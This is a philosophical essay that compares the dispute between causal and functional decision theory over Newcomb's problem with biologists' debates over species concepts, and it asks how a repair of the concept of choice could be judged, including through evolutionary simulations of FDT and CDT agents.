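Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, suggests that disagreements of this kind depend on how close together we think the possible referents are. Suppose coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams. We conclude that there are ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, if proper mass is the only real quantity near Newton's description, his word "mass" can refer to it even though some of what he believed was false. But if there are many candidates close together, a small error in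 the description may make the word refer to a different one.

### What "the best option" referred to

Before Newcomb's problem, people had little reason to distinguish the option with the best effects from the option that would be the best news. "The best option" may therefore have referred partly to each of these, and partly to whatever FDT and UDT recommend. On Field's account, it is true that taking $10 is a better option than taking $5, but neither true nor false that taking both boxes is the best option in Newcomb's problem, because CDT recommends it and the other theories don't. Bales reaches a similar verdict by arguing that rational permissibility is vague.

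Causal decision theorists could reply as Earman and Fine did, by saying that people always used "the best option" to mean the one that brings about the most good, and that good news was only a sign of it. But a defender of FDT can point to another ordinary belief, that the best option should not reliably leave people poorer. As with mass, each side can choose a familiar belief that its own theory preserves.

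Norton's distinction suggests that studying how people used the phrase won't easily settle this. Spencer's quantities, which hold more or less of the past fixed, lie between EDT and CDT, and Kment's weighted average can fall anywhere between them. If all of these are serious candidates, past usage probably doesn't single one out, but it might if only a few of them turn out to matter for a general theory of choice.

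There may also be no answer to whether determinism shows that nobody ever chooses. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, discusses a similar question about beliefs. Some philosophers argued that if the brain contains no states with a certain causal structure, there are no beliefs. Papineau thinks it is indeterminate whether this follows, and asks what could determine whether the assumption about structure belongs to the definition of "belief". It may be equally unclear whether open futures belong to the definition of "choice".

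Agreement in familiar cases does not answer this question. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz 2011) describes a theorem about an old theory that succeeded in some area where its replacement also succeeds. Under natural conditions, some of the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond, within that area, to expressions in the new one. Schurz applies the theorem to mass and to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. So we can find a counterpart for an old concept in the cases where it worked and still abandon the old concept.

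A physicist can write the equations with either proper or relativistic mass and predict the same path for an electron, so she does not have to decide which is really mass. An agent can also calculate both the causal and the evidential value of each option, but if the two values favor different options, it can act on only one of the values.

### What would count as a measurement?

Physicists accepted relativity because it explained what they observed, not because it offered an attractive definition of simultaneity. Experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Einstein's two principles explained why. His later theory of gravity correctly predicted how far the Sun bends starlight and accounted for a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. In these cases the rival theories implied different observations.

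Observations about Newcomb's problem don't favor one decision theory in this way. By Bayes's rule, new evidence changes the relative probability of two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people who take one box find a million dollars. The description of the predictor led causal decision theorists and defenders of FDT to expect this equally, so it gives neither side a reason to change its mind about which choice was rational.

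Measurement cannot settle the choice of ε either, but this does little harm. Someone who sets her clocks by an unusual value can still catch her train if she converts the timetable too. If the choice of a decision theory is a convention, it has consequences that Reichenbach's did not, because a program that follows CDT instead of FDT will defect against its copy and earn 1 instead of 2.

We could treat such earnings as our measurements. Researchers could run programs against copies of themselves, strangers and predictors, and count what each program earns. The results would help someone decide which program to build, though they would have to choose which opponents to include and how often each appears. A causal decision theorist could accept all the results, and even recommend building a program that cooperates with its copies, without agreeing that cooperating is rational.

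We can also test whether two copies of a program behave alike by giving them the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If the outputs always match, an agent should expect its copy to do what it does. But the test doesn't show what would have happened if one copy had given a different output, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to imagine the other copy's output changing too.

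## What evolution did to the concept of species

The theory of evolution showed that species were not what many naturalists had taken them to be. Biologists kept the word, and they now define it in several conflicting ways. This suggests that repairing a concept doesn't require finding a single successor, even though most physicists now use only proper mass. If biologists can work with several definitions of species, perhaps decision theorists can do the same with counterfactuals.

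### From fixed kinds to branches

On an older view, a species is a kind of thing, as gold is. All and only gold atoms have 79 protons, and this explains gold's other properties. A species would similarly have an essence, a feature that all and only its members share and that explains what they are like. Many naturalists also believed that species never change. Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming species in the 18th century, at first held that there are as many as God originally created.

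Common descent is hard to reconcile with this view. If all living things have common ancestors, species must change and split, and descendants can lose any trait their ancestors had. Species also have no sharp beginning. One could trace a tiger's ancestors back to animals that were not tigers without finding a cub of a different species from its mother. Darwin concluded that "species" was a convenient label for individuals that closely resemble one another, though he kept the word in the title of his book.

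This story is a little too simple. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities*, a 2025 paper, describes how the biologist Ernst Mayr first criticized a rival definition of species in 1942, began calling it "typological" and associating it with Plato about a decade later, and then extended the contrast to biology as a whole. Not all earlier naturalists believed in essences. Brigandt (2003), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, notes that for Buffon and Lamarck it was an open question whether any biological feature defined species. The ordinary concept of choice may also have been less uniform than Leong's description suggests.

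### Deciding what a word applies to

Deutsch suggested that biologists may have discovered what "fish" had referred to all along, and many philosophers think the same about words like "water". Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that scientists usually decided rather than discovered what such words refer to. On his account, people had used the words without settling every case, and scientists made them more precise once they knew more.

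"Species" is one of his examples. Before Darwin, naturalists assumed that a species included all the relatives of its members. Biologists who accepted common descent dropped this assumption. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that they could have kept it, but would then have had to conclude that there is only one species and that no species has ever evolved into another.

Whales and jade show that scientists follow no consistent policy in such cases. Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish. But when chemists found that jade was two different minerals, people went on calling both jade. The facts still limit what anyone can sensibly decide. According to a review in Metapsychology, scientists could have ruled that whales were fish, but not that they were rodents.

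In his 2004 review of the book, Robert Wilson asks why a change in meaning should rule out a discovery. Perhaps biologists changed what they meant by "bird" because they had discovered something about birds. This is a fair objection, and the case of species seems to involve both a discovery and a decision about meaning. Biologists discovered that all organisms are related, and they decided to keep speaking of many species.

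If determinism is true, we may similarly have to decide whether a choice requires an open future, and LaPorte's argument suggests that earlier usage may not settle the question. But biologists who had dropped the old assumption about relatives still had to say what a species was, and they gave several answers.

### Three ways to divide the oaks

Mayr's answer was the biological, or interbreeding, concept, under which a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Under the phylogenetic concept, a species is a branch of the family tree, usually the smallest one that biologists can tell apart from others. Under the ecological concept, it is a group of organisms that share a way of life, and natural selection keeps them alike.

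These concepts agree about humans and chimpanzees, but oaks are harder to classify. Bur oaks and swamp white oaks grow together in parts of North America and produce fertile hybrids. In 1976 the biologist Leigh Van Valen suggested that a bur oak in Quebec might exchange more genes with the swamp white oaks around it than with bur oaks in Texas.

| Concept | What unites a species | Bur oaks and swamp white oaks |
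|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | exchange of genes | one species, if we apply the rule strictly |
| Phylogenetic | a shared branch of the family tree | depends on which genes we use to draw the tree |
| Ecological | a shared way of life | two species, because swamp white oaks need wetter ground |

The phylogenetic answer is uncertain because it depends on which DNA is compared. Oaks of different kinds that grow in the same place often share the DNA in their chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, so an evolutionary tree based on this DNA tends to group oaks by location. A tree based on the DNA in the cell nucleus mostly groups them by kind.

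No species concept works for every organism. Many microbes reproduce without mating, so we can't sort them by who breeds with whom. Microbes also pass genes to unrelated neighbors, which makes it difficult to place them on a single branching tree. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this problem probably can't be solved for single-celled organisms, which are most of the organisms alive.

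### Half as many again, or twice as many

The number of species depends heavily on which concept biologists use. In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) searched the literature for groups of organisms that had been classified both with a phylogenetic concept and with some other concept. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species than the others, with smaller populations and ranges. For the same number of organisms, 48% more species means that the average population is about a third smaller.

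This figure might not hold for all living things, because biologists may be more likely to reclassify groups they already suspect of containing unrecognized species. A later study of birds, *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (2016), found an even larger difference. It examined physical features in one sample of species and genes in another, largely separate sample. Both estimates were about twice the number of kinds of birds that the interbreeding concept recognizes, with physical features giving 18,043.

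Biologists disagree about whether these extra species are real. *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* points out that populations can form separate branches very early in their divergence. The phylogenetic concept may then split organisms that clearly still belong to one species.

These decisions can affect conservation. On its Red List of threatened species, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes a species as vulnerable if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals. A species with 1,800 would not qualify on that ground, but if taxonomists divided it into two species of 900, both would. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* (Garnett, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of whether splitting has raised the threat levels of mammals and birds have had mixed results.

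### Keeping or dropping the general concept

In 1984 the philosopher Philip Kitcher defended pluralism about species, the view that different ways of dividing organisms into species can be equally legitimate because biologists ask different questions. Someone studying how a gene spreads needs to know which oaks interbreed, while someone studying how oaks compete for water may need to know which ones live in the same way.

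Marc Ereshefsky concluded, more radically, that there is no general category of species and that biologists should replace the word with more specific ones. He argued that interbreeding, common descent and ecological selection are real forces that produce three kinds of group, which he called biospecies, phylospecies and ecospecies. These groups share no feature that distinguishes all of them from larger groups like families. Russell had also wanted to drop a word, "cause", but he did not propose several new kinds of cause to replace it.

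Brigandt accepts pluralism but rejects Ereshefsky's conclusion. He thinks people noticed a pattern in nature before they could explain it. Organisms seem to fall into groups whose members are strikingly similar, and people from different cultures largely agree on what these groups are. Biologists then looked for whatever produces the pattern. Brigandt calls a concept that begins this way an investigative-kind concept. If scientists find that several mechanisms produce the pattern, the concept may split, but this need not make the general concept useless.

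Brigandt thinks scientists should give up such a concept if it can no longer play a part in the generalizations it was supposed to support, and if its replacements serve purposes that have little to do with its original purpose or with each other. He argues that this has not happened to "species". Interbreeding, descent and ecology overlap and reinforce one another, so an ecologist can't ignore which organisms interbreed. Biologists also measure biodiversity and explain how new species arise without first choosing a definition.

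Biologists also use the general concept to judge new definitions. For example, some taxonomists proposed grouping organisms by overall similarity, without regard to evolution. Other biologists largely rejected this because it did not do what they needed a species concept to do. If "species" were only a label for three unrelated ideas, it would be hard to explain what grounds biologists could have for rejecting a fourth.

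Ereshefsky's proposal would cause practical difficulties too. Odenbaugh, in *Threading the Needle*, points out that laws such as the US Endangered Species Act presuppose that a species category exists. One could keep the word "species" in law while denying it a place in biological theory, but somebody would still have to decide what the laws protect.

### One concept and several kinds of evidence

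The biologist Kevin de Queiroz (2005), in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences*, argues that the rival definitions all treat species as segments of lineages. A lineage is a population, or a set of connected populations, that continues through time from ancestors to descendants. He proposes that evolving separately from other lineages is the only property a species must have. He therefore treats an inability to breed with outsiders, a distinctive trait or a separate branch on the family tree as evidence that a lineage is separate, not as part of the definition.

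In 2007 he used this idea to explain why biologists disagree. After a population divides, its two halves may come to differ in color, way of life and mating habits at different times and in no fixed order. Biologists who look for different properties will therefore recognize two species at different stages, though they agree before the split and long after it.

This explanation makes the conflict much easier to understand, but it doesn't tell us where one species ends and another begins. De Queiroz himself distinguishes what species are from how to infer their limits. Two biologists can agree that species are separate lineages and still disagree about whether the oaks are separate enough to count as different species.

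Recent writers consider much of the conceptual dispute settled, though for different reasons. *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation* reports that most concepts agree about lineages and differ in the criteria for recognizing them, which is close to de Queiroz's view. *Evolution, Development, and the Incoherence of Sex* calls the problem largely resolved because biologists now accept that both their theories of species and their criteria vary, which sounds more like Kitcher's view.

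Philosophers still disagree about whether species have essences. Michael Devitt has defended essences by separating the question of what makes a group a species from the question of what makes an animal, say, a tiger. He thinks the usual species concepts answer only the first question, so they leave room for tigers to have an essence. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* (2025) examines how the two questions are related and concludes that his argument fails.

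Most people who assess threatened species ignore these debates. Garnett and colleagues contacted 122 expert groups that work on the Red List, and all but six replied. Only a few mammal groups and the organization responsible for birds reported using a particular species concept. The bird experts use the interbreeding concept, and two mammal groups have deliberately adopted a phylogenetic one. Biologists who use different concepts can therefore contribute to the same list, at least while they work on different animals.

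### Different theories for different tasks

Decision theorists could try Kitcher's solution by assigning their theories to different tasks. Perhaps CDT is the right theory for advising someone already standing in front of the boxes, and FDT or UDT for designing a program that others will predict. The adviser and the designer might then both be right about Newcomb's problem, as an ecologist and a historian of evolution can both be right about the same oaks.

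This is partly true, but the designer may not need a different theory. Suppose a programmer writes a program, and the predictor then reads the code and decides whether to fill box B. The code causes the prediction, so CDT agrees with EDT and FDT that the programmer should write a program that takes one box.

Suppose the predictor filled or emptied the box last week, after studying the programmer instead of the program. The code can no longer affect the contents. CDT now favors a program that takes both boxes, while FDT still favors one that takes only B, as long as the predictor modelled how the programmer decides. So even when we are designing agents rather than advising them, CDT and FDT still disagree whenever somebody has already predicted the choice we are evaluating.

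The two tasks can also conflict. A CDT programmer might build a program to take one box, but a CDT adviser would still tell the finished program to take both. The ecologist's and the historian's tasks don't conflict in this way, because counting two ecological species doesn't prevent anyone from drawing a family tree.

By Brigandt's conditions, we should probably keep a general concept of what would happen if we chose differently. The rival theories were all meant to guide choice, and they agree about most everyday decisions. The concept also lets us reject some proposals, such as the procedure that takes $5 instead of $10. Our agreement about the easy cases resembles the pattern that first led people to speak of species. It gives us a reason to look for something that explains the agreement, though Brigandt allows that several definitions might play the concept's role equally well.

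### What a unified account of choice would need

Following de Queiroz would require a notion that all the decision theories share. The obvious candidate is dependence. Each theory could be an attempt to identify which things depend on the agent's decision, and causal influence, correlation and a shared algorithm might all be evidence of such dependence. This would explain why the theories usually agree.

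Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, which is a step toward treating causal influence as only evidence of something else. A causal decision theorist won't accept that further claim, because accepting it would mean abandoning causal decision theory. Biologists who use the interbreeding concept can make a similar concession about species. They can give it up as a definition and go on studying which populations interbreed, since they too think of species as lineages.

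A unified account would also have to explain when the kinds of evidence conflict. De Queiroz can explain this for species because a process, the gradual separation of lineages, produces the various properties at different times. For choice, we would need to explain why a copy's act depends on the agent's decision but a lesion doesn't. We can't just observe that most people want to cooperate with the copy and to smoke, because we need the account to determine whether they are right.

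The explanation would also have to cover intermediate cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons only somewhat like you. Biologists can record that two oak lineages are partly separate, but you have to either cooperate or defect, so a unified theory would need more than the claim that dependence comes in degrees.

### Two lists, but one act

Taxonomists can cope with disagreement about what counts as a species by recording more than one answer. The Red List can include subspecies and separate populations alongside full species. Garnett and colleagues found two groups working on mammals that use the interbreeding concept but also try to conserve genetic diversity among subspecies. These groups can recognize fewer species without giving up the diversity that a finer classification would have helped them protect.

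An agent can't take only one box and also take both, so it has to follow one theory or combine several by a rule like those Bales proposes. Causal and evidential decision theorists may also disagree about the rule.

Taxonomists have less freedom when others act on their lists. CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in wildlife, has its own taxonomic lists, and 68 of the 82 Red List groups that deal with species it covers use different ones. Such mismatches can create loopholes, and a country that wants to follow both CITES and the Red List has to reconcile their classifications in its laws. A customs officer also has to let a shipment through or stop it, however many species concepts there are.

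Even so, people who write such laws can often avoid the dispute by asking what a law is for. The Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, some distinct populations. Congress could protect these groups without deciding whether biologists should call them species. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, people agree that the agent wants as much money as possible but still disagree about how many boxes it should take.

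## How one repair could be judged better than another

We have no neutral way to judge repairs of the concept of choice by asking which one would make its users richest. Everyone in the dispute about Newcomb's problem wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible, but "would make its users richest" is a counterfactual, and the theories differ on how to construct counterfactuals. So someone who gives up looking for the one correct way to compare options still needs a way to compare repairs.

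### Leong's circle

Leong described this problem in a June 2021 essay, more than a year before he traced our trouble with counterfactuals to determinism. Unlike David Lewis, he did not believe that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so he assumed that people construct counterfactuals. People construct things for a purpose, so he asked what would be wrong with constructing crazy counterfactuals. For example, someone might expect the world to explode if they published an essay, or fill in the future with random events.

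To say that such a person would do badly, we have to imagine them in various situations and compare their results with other people's. We also have to decide which situations are possible. Suppose someone thinks that the only possible worlds are the actual one and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We would object that they have left out nearly everything that matters and will choose badly, but we would again be relying on our own view of what is possible.

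Leong concluded that an agent starting with a certain set of possible worlds will approve of decision theories based on that set. It will think that agents using a different set choose worse, except where the difference doesn't matter.

Newcomb's problem shows how this could happen. Suppose the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and two judges evaluate the theories by asking which agents would do better. One judge imagines worlds in which the contents of B stay the same whatever the agent does, and finds that agents who take both boxes get $1,000 more. The other imagines worlds in which the contents match the choice 99% of the time, and finds that agents who take one box get far more. Each judge ends up approving the theory they started with.

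A reader objected that a sensible agent knows it isn't omniscient, so it need not think its own set of possible worlds is best. It can learn from an expert that something it thought possible is not. This is true of ordinary facts, such as whether a bridge can carry a truck. But the two judges may agree about all the facts, including the predictor's record, in which case an expert on predictors would have nothing to teach either of them.

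### A prize for getting out

Leong thought the circle might be acceptable, because any attempt to justify our beliefs must either go round in a circle or stop at something we can't justify. But he admitted he did not know how to develop this into a theory of counterfactuals. In January 2022 he offered $1,000 for the best essay on the subject. He wanted entrants to consider whether we can justify, or even understand, counterfactuals without already using them.

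The winner was *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, who accepts that people make up counterfactuals but argues that causes are real. The laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, which was part of Russell's case against causes. Tailcalled replies that entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, has kept increasing. Hardly any final state of the universe would lead back to an orderly beginning, so the best explanation is that the universe began in an orderly state and developed forwards.

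Suppose this is right, and you are choosing which of two AI programs to deploy. You care only about the consequences, and a program can affect the world only through its outputs. The two programs behave identically except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. CDT always selects the act whose effects have the highest expected value, so you should expect better results from the one that follows it more often.

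This argument reduces how much we have to assume. Once we can say what would happen if we deployed each program, we have a reason to build programs that make many further causal judgments. But the argument works only under restrictive conditions. tailcalled points out that if the code is on a public website, other people can read it and predict what the program will do. The program may then face something like Newcomb's problem, where, on this account, CDT fails. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power, since no real program could apply CDT exactly.

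The essay then tries to do without the initial counterfactual too. Evolution produces many slightly different organisms, and some leave more descendants than others. We can therefore say that organisms that reasoned causally became common, without saying how they would have done if they had reasoned differently. tailcalled admits that the circularity may return if we add that they became common *because* they reasoned causally.

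A reader objected that you need a decision theory before you can decide whether one theory outperforms another. This seems right about the argument from deployment. If a rival company's engineers reason as you do, an FDT agent in your place would also consider what they will deploy, while a CDT agent would treat their choice as fixed. The objection doesn't apply to the argument from evolution as long as that argument only describes what happened, but then we can't use it to choose a theory.

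Another reply to Leong tries to construct counterfactuals from actual events. It defines your peers as a group in which everyone who does the same thing gets the same result. To find out what would happen if you took both boxes, you look at what happened to peers who took both. If the peers who took one box got a million dollars and those who took both got very little, you should take one.

This is an attractive idea, but you have to identify your peers before you know your own result. Leong pointed out that no two people are in exactly the same situation. To count people who wore red shirts as your peers when you wore yellow, you will want to say that wearing red would have made no difference, which is another counterfactual. The proposal also has much in common with EDT. If you count all smokers and abstainers as your peers, it implies that you shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

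### Who ends up richer?

The best-known argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

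People who took one box did much better on average. But among those who found B full, and among those who found it empty, the people who took both boxes got $1,000 more. David Lewis and other causal decision theorists therefore reply that the two groups were offered different options. Most one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while most two-boxers took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing. On this view, the two-boxers chose well but were unlucky in what they were offered.

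Berkeley's graduate admissions figures had a similar structure, and there it was fair to compare only applicants to the same department. The theories disagree about whether it is fair here to compare only people who found the same amount in box B. We should hold the contents fixed if they are simply part of the situation, but compare the averages if they vary with how the agent decides. Both sides can accept every number in the table, so the argument from riches does not remove the circularity.

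In 2018 the philosopher Preston Greene used the name "success-first" for decision theories that closely connect being rational with doing well. He had in mind theories whose users end up rich in Newcomb's problem, whether or not they can see into box B. David Gauthier had similarly proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if a person could expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical researcher who tests how well drugs treat a disease.

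Suppose we ran such a test by assigning people at random to learn CDT or FDT, having the predictor study them, and then offering them the boxes. Those who had learned FDT would leave with more money. But a causal decision theorist would expect this too, because the lessons came before the prediction and helped to cause it. They could recommend the lessons in FDT and still advise everyone to take both boxes afterwards. A drug trial is easier to interpret because everyone agrees that a drug worth prescribing is also worth taking.

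### Fair problems

Success is also poor evidence if the test arbitrarily favors one theory. Suppose a millionaire gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else. CDT agents would end up richest, but this wouldn't make CDT a better theory. Defenders of FDT therefore restrict their claims to fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what an agent does and not on how it decides.

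Some decision theorists consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor fills box B for anyone she expects to take only that box, whether that person follows evidential decision theory, follows functional decision theory, or just dislikes the color of the other box. We can check this without settling any difficult counterfactuals by sending in agents who take only box B for different reasons and seeing whether they get the same amount.

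But what an agent "does" has to include more than the act it performs. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills B only if she thinks the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. An agent that finds B empty may have lost the million because of what it would have done if B had been full. A causal decision theorist could propose a narrower definition that counts a problem as fair only if the payoff depends solely on the agent's act and its effects. By that standard both versions are unfair, because the payoff depends partly on a prediction that the act can't affect.

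The wider definition is not arbitrary, because it excludes the millionaire's prize and includes ordinary situations in which people treat us according to what they expect us to do. But unlike the narrower one, it counts the results that FDT is good at getting, so someone who doubts FDT will also doubt that it is the right definition of fairness.

### An evolutionary contest

We could let agents compete and see which ones survive, which would avoid arguments about what they would have earned. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) did this in a computer simulation where agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce and those that earned less were more likely to die.

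The first game was a prisoner's dilemma, with the following payoffs for the agent in each row:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 7 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 10 | 4 |

The population had 10,000 agents, in equal numbers of three types. Cooperators always cooperated. Defectors always defected, as CDT agents do when they play only once. Each agent gave off a signal that identified its type correctly 90% of the time, and FDT agents used this signal to choose. An FDT agent assumed that other FDT agents who received the same signal would make the same choice, so it cooperated with opponents who seemed to follow FDT and defected against the rest.

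In the first generation, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators. In each generation, every agent played 100 games, and the simulation then replaced 1% of the agents according to their earnings and gave 0.1% a new type at random. FDT took over the population. When Topper reduced the signal's accuracy to 60% or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than Defectors. At about 65%, FDT eventually dominated.

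FDT also won when Defectors began with a large majority, but this result is less impressive than it looks because it depended on random mutations. At first, FDT agents were so rare that they too defected against everyone and earned the same as Defectors. Mutations kept producing more of them, and they began to cooperate and earn more only when the two types were about equally common. Without mutations, Defectors kept their majority of about nine to one.

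The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Box A held 1,000, box B held 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor was 99% accurate. If an FDT agent saw both boxes full, it took only B. If B was empty, it took A. Its expected payoff was

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

A CDT agent took everything it saw, and could expect

0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations it made no difference whether the population had started with any FDT agents. When the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy were random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. Its advantage depends on both the payoffs and the accuracy. If the predictor is only 60% accurate, for example, taking one box is better only if B can hold more than three times as much as A.

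In the third game, each agent guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to come as close as possible to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the agents guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents would guess the same number as they did, and so guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. CDT agents guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

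The design of this game favored FDT. The CDT agents ignored other CDT agents when they estimated the average, though nothing in CDT requires this. A CDT agent can still predict what similar agents will guess, even though it can't influence their guesses. Topper concedes that these CDT agents are rather shallow, but expects that any causal model they made of one another would also be imperfect.

### What survival measures

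Whether a type of agent becomes common is a matter of fact that we can check without counterfactuals, but the result depends on which rivals and games the experimenter includes. Suppose we add to the first game an agent that gives off the same signals as an FDT agent but always defects. FDT opponents will mistake it for another FDT agent 90% of the time and cooperate, so the impostor can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against them. Against an equal mixture of the three original types, it can expect 7.8 per game, which is more than the FDT agents' 6.8. If impostors became common enough, FDT agents would stop cooperating and lose their advantage.

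We could reply that good impostors are rare, or that programs will be able to read each other's code. Topper defends the simulation this way, arguing that people partly reveal their intentions in their faces and behavior, and that AI systems could reveal theirs more completely. This is a good reason to study such environments. But to choose a theory using the results, we have to judge which environments our agents might face and how they would do in each. That judgment is counterfactual for every environment except the one they end up in.

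Which agent does better also depends on how we keep score. In the game with transparent boxes, suppose an FDT agent and a CDT agent each play 100 rounds, and the predictor makes one mistake about each. The FDT agent sees both boxes full 99 times and takes 10,000 each time. The CDT agent sees them full once and takes 11,000. If we add up all the rounds, the FDT agent wins easily, but if we compare only the rounds in which an agent sees two full boxes, the CDT agent earns more per round. Evolution selects on the total over all rounds, but a causal decision theorist would compare agents who saw the same boxes.

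Survival is also evidence only about behavior. An agent with a fixed rule to cooperate whenever it sees the FDT signal would spread as well as an FDT agent under the same conditions, even if it had no concept of a counterfactual. The simulated FDT agents do not follow their theory perfectly either. In a population made up entirely of FDT agents, each is certain that its opponent follows FDT but still defects when it receives the wrong signal. Topper says a better simulation would correct this.

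### A standard for acts or a program to build

Some of this disagreement exists because people want decision theories for different purposes. In an online discussion in 2019, a participant sympathetic to CDT distinguished a criterion, the standard for whether a choice is right, from a procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. Even if CDT is the correct criterion, we need not build agents that use it as a procedure. As we saw with the programmer whose code a predictor will read, building an agent that takes one box can be the right choice by CDT's criterion.

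Moral philosophers are familiar with theories like this. A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but may also think that people who are always calculating happiness make their friends miserable. The utilitarian should then encourage people to think about something else. Philosophers don't usually consider this a refutation of utilitarianism.

An example by the philosopher William MacAskill shows why someone might keep CDT as a criterion. You must take one of two boxes, the left for free or the right for $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You can see a bomb in the left box. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the bomb will kill you.

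Defenders of FDT reply that taking the left box is an excellent policy because it saves $100 almost every time and kills you only if the predictor makes a mistake. Averaged over all the cases you might face, it is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. They add that, as the problem is set up, this situation almost never occurs. Their critics answer that you are in it anyway, and that it can't be rational to do something you know will make things worse.

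People want a theory never to recommend making things worse, and also to recommend that we follow it. The participant who favored CDT was willing to give up the second requirement. Another participant wondered whether there might be no correct criterion, as in voting, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of ranking candidates by voters' preferences satisfies a short list of attractive conditions. The first participant answered that if we learn that a politician can't be both incompetent and a brilliant schemer, we drop one of these beliefs and go on believing that the politician exists. But we have independent evidence that the politician exists, whereas the existence of a single correct criterion is part of what is in dispute.

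If a repair is meant as a procedure to build into a program, we can reasonably judge it by how well such programs do in situations like those we expect. But if it is meant as a criterion of rational choice, a causal decision theorist can accept all those results and still keep CDT.

A defender of FDT in the discussion thought this distinction explained less than it seemed to. They argued that a good decision in a brain is good for the same reasons as a good decision in a machine, and that FDT researchers want general principles of good reasoning more than code for a particular program. They also found it odd to call taking both boxes correct if a better-prepared version of you would have taken one. This view is natural for anyone who hopes to repair the ordinary concept of choice, since people use that concept when they are already standing in front of the boxes. But it means that a program's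 success is not enough to support the repair.

### When a circle is harmless

Leong's *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022) contains a more hopeful example. He discusses Stephen Casper's argument that an agent outside the universe, using CDT to choose the source code of an agent inside it, should choose code that follows FDT. This looks self-defeating, because if we then reject CDT, we seem to have no reason to trust its recommendation. Leong answers that we have to start reasoning from somewhere. He regards the step from CDT to FDT as part of a search for reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our particular judgments until they fit together. He claims only that this is a plausible way to handle the circularity.

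Yudkowsky defends a similar procedure in his essay on Arbital. He thinks the word "should" may need repair, because many people take it to refer to an irreducible property of rightness that would move any sufficiently intelligent and well-informed agent to act. But to say we should repair the word, he has to use it before he has repaired it. He hopes once we have a clearer idea of what "should" means, we will still think we should have looked for one. He accepts that someone could call this circular, but prefers to call it self-consistent.

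Consistency alone is a weak test, since an agent that had given up on "should" altogether would see no reason to return to it. Arbital therefore recommends staying ready to abandon a new theory if it turns out to have serious problems. People may be lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who adopts a bad theory still has the intuitions that count against it. A program that replaces its own decision theory might keep nothing that would later lead it to change back.

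One of Leong's critics pointed out that some circular reasoning is plainly worthless. "You owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000" does not establish a debt, and we could use the same argument for any amount. The invention of the thermometer involved a better kind of circularity. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of warm and cold, then used them to correct that sense. But the readings could have disagreed with people's sensations, or with one another, which would have given people reason to give up the instrument.

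So circular reasoning is harmless only if it can count against its own starting point. Leong makes a similar point when he compares his view with Kant's. Kant thought that we can't help perceiving the world in terms of space and time, and that we can therefore know certain things about them without evidence. Leong agrees that we have to begin with some such framework, but thinks that evidence can lead us to revise it, as it did when physicists accepted relativity.

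CDT meets this condition in part. A CDT agent that expects someone to predict its choices later will see that it would do better with another procedure, so Leong's claim that agents approve the theory they start with is too strong. EDT can also fail by its own standard. Before the coin toss that may lead a predictor to ask for $10, an EDT agent would prefer to be an agent that pays, but it will refuse once the coin has landed heads. But the agent that takes $5 instead of $10 may never discover its mistake, because its own counterfactuals imply that it chose well. Someone else has to show it an agent that takes the $10 and gets $10.

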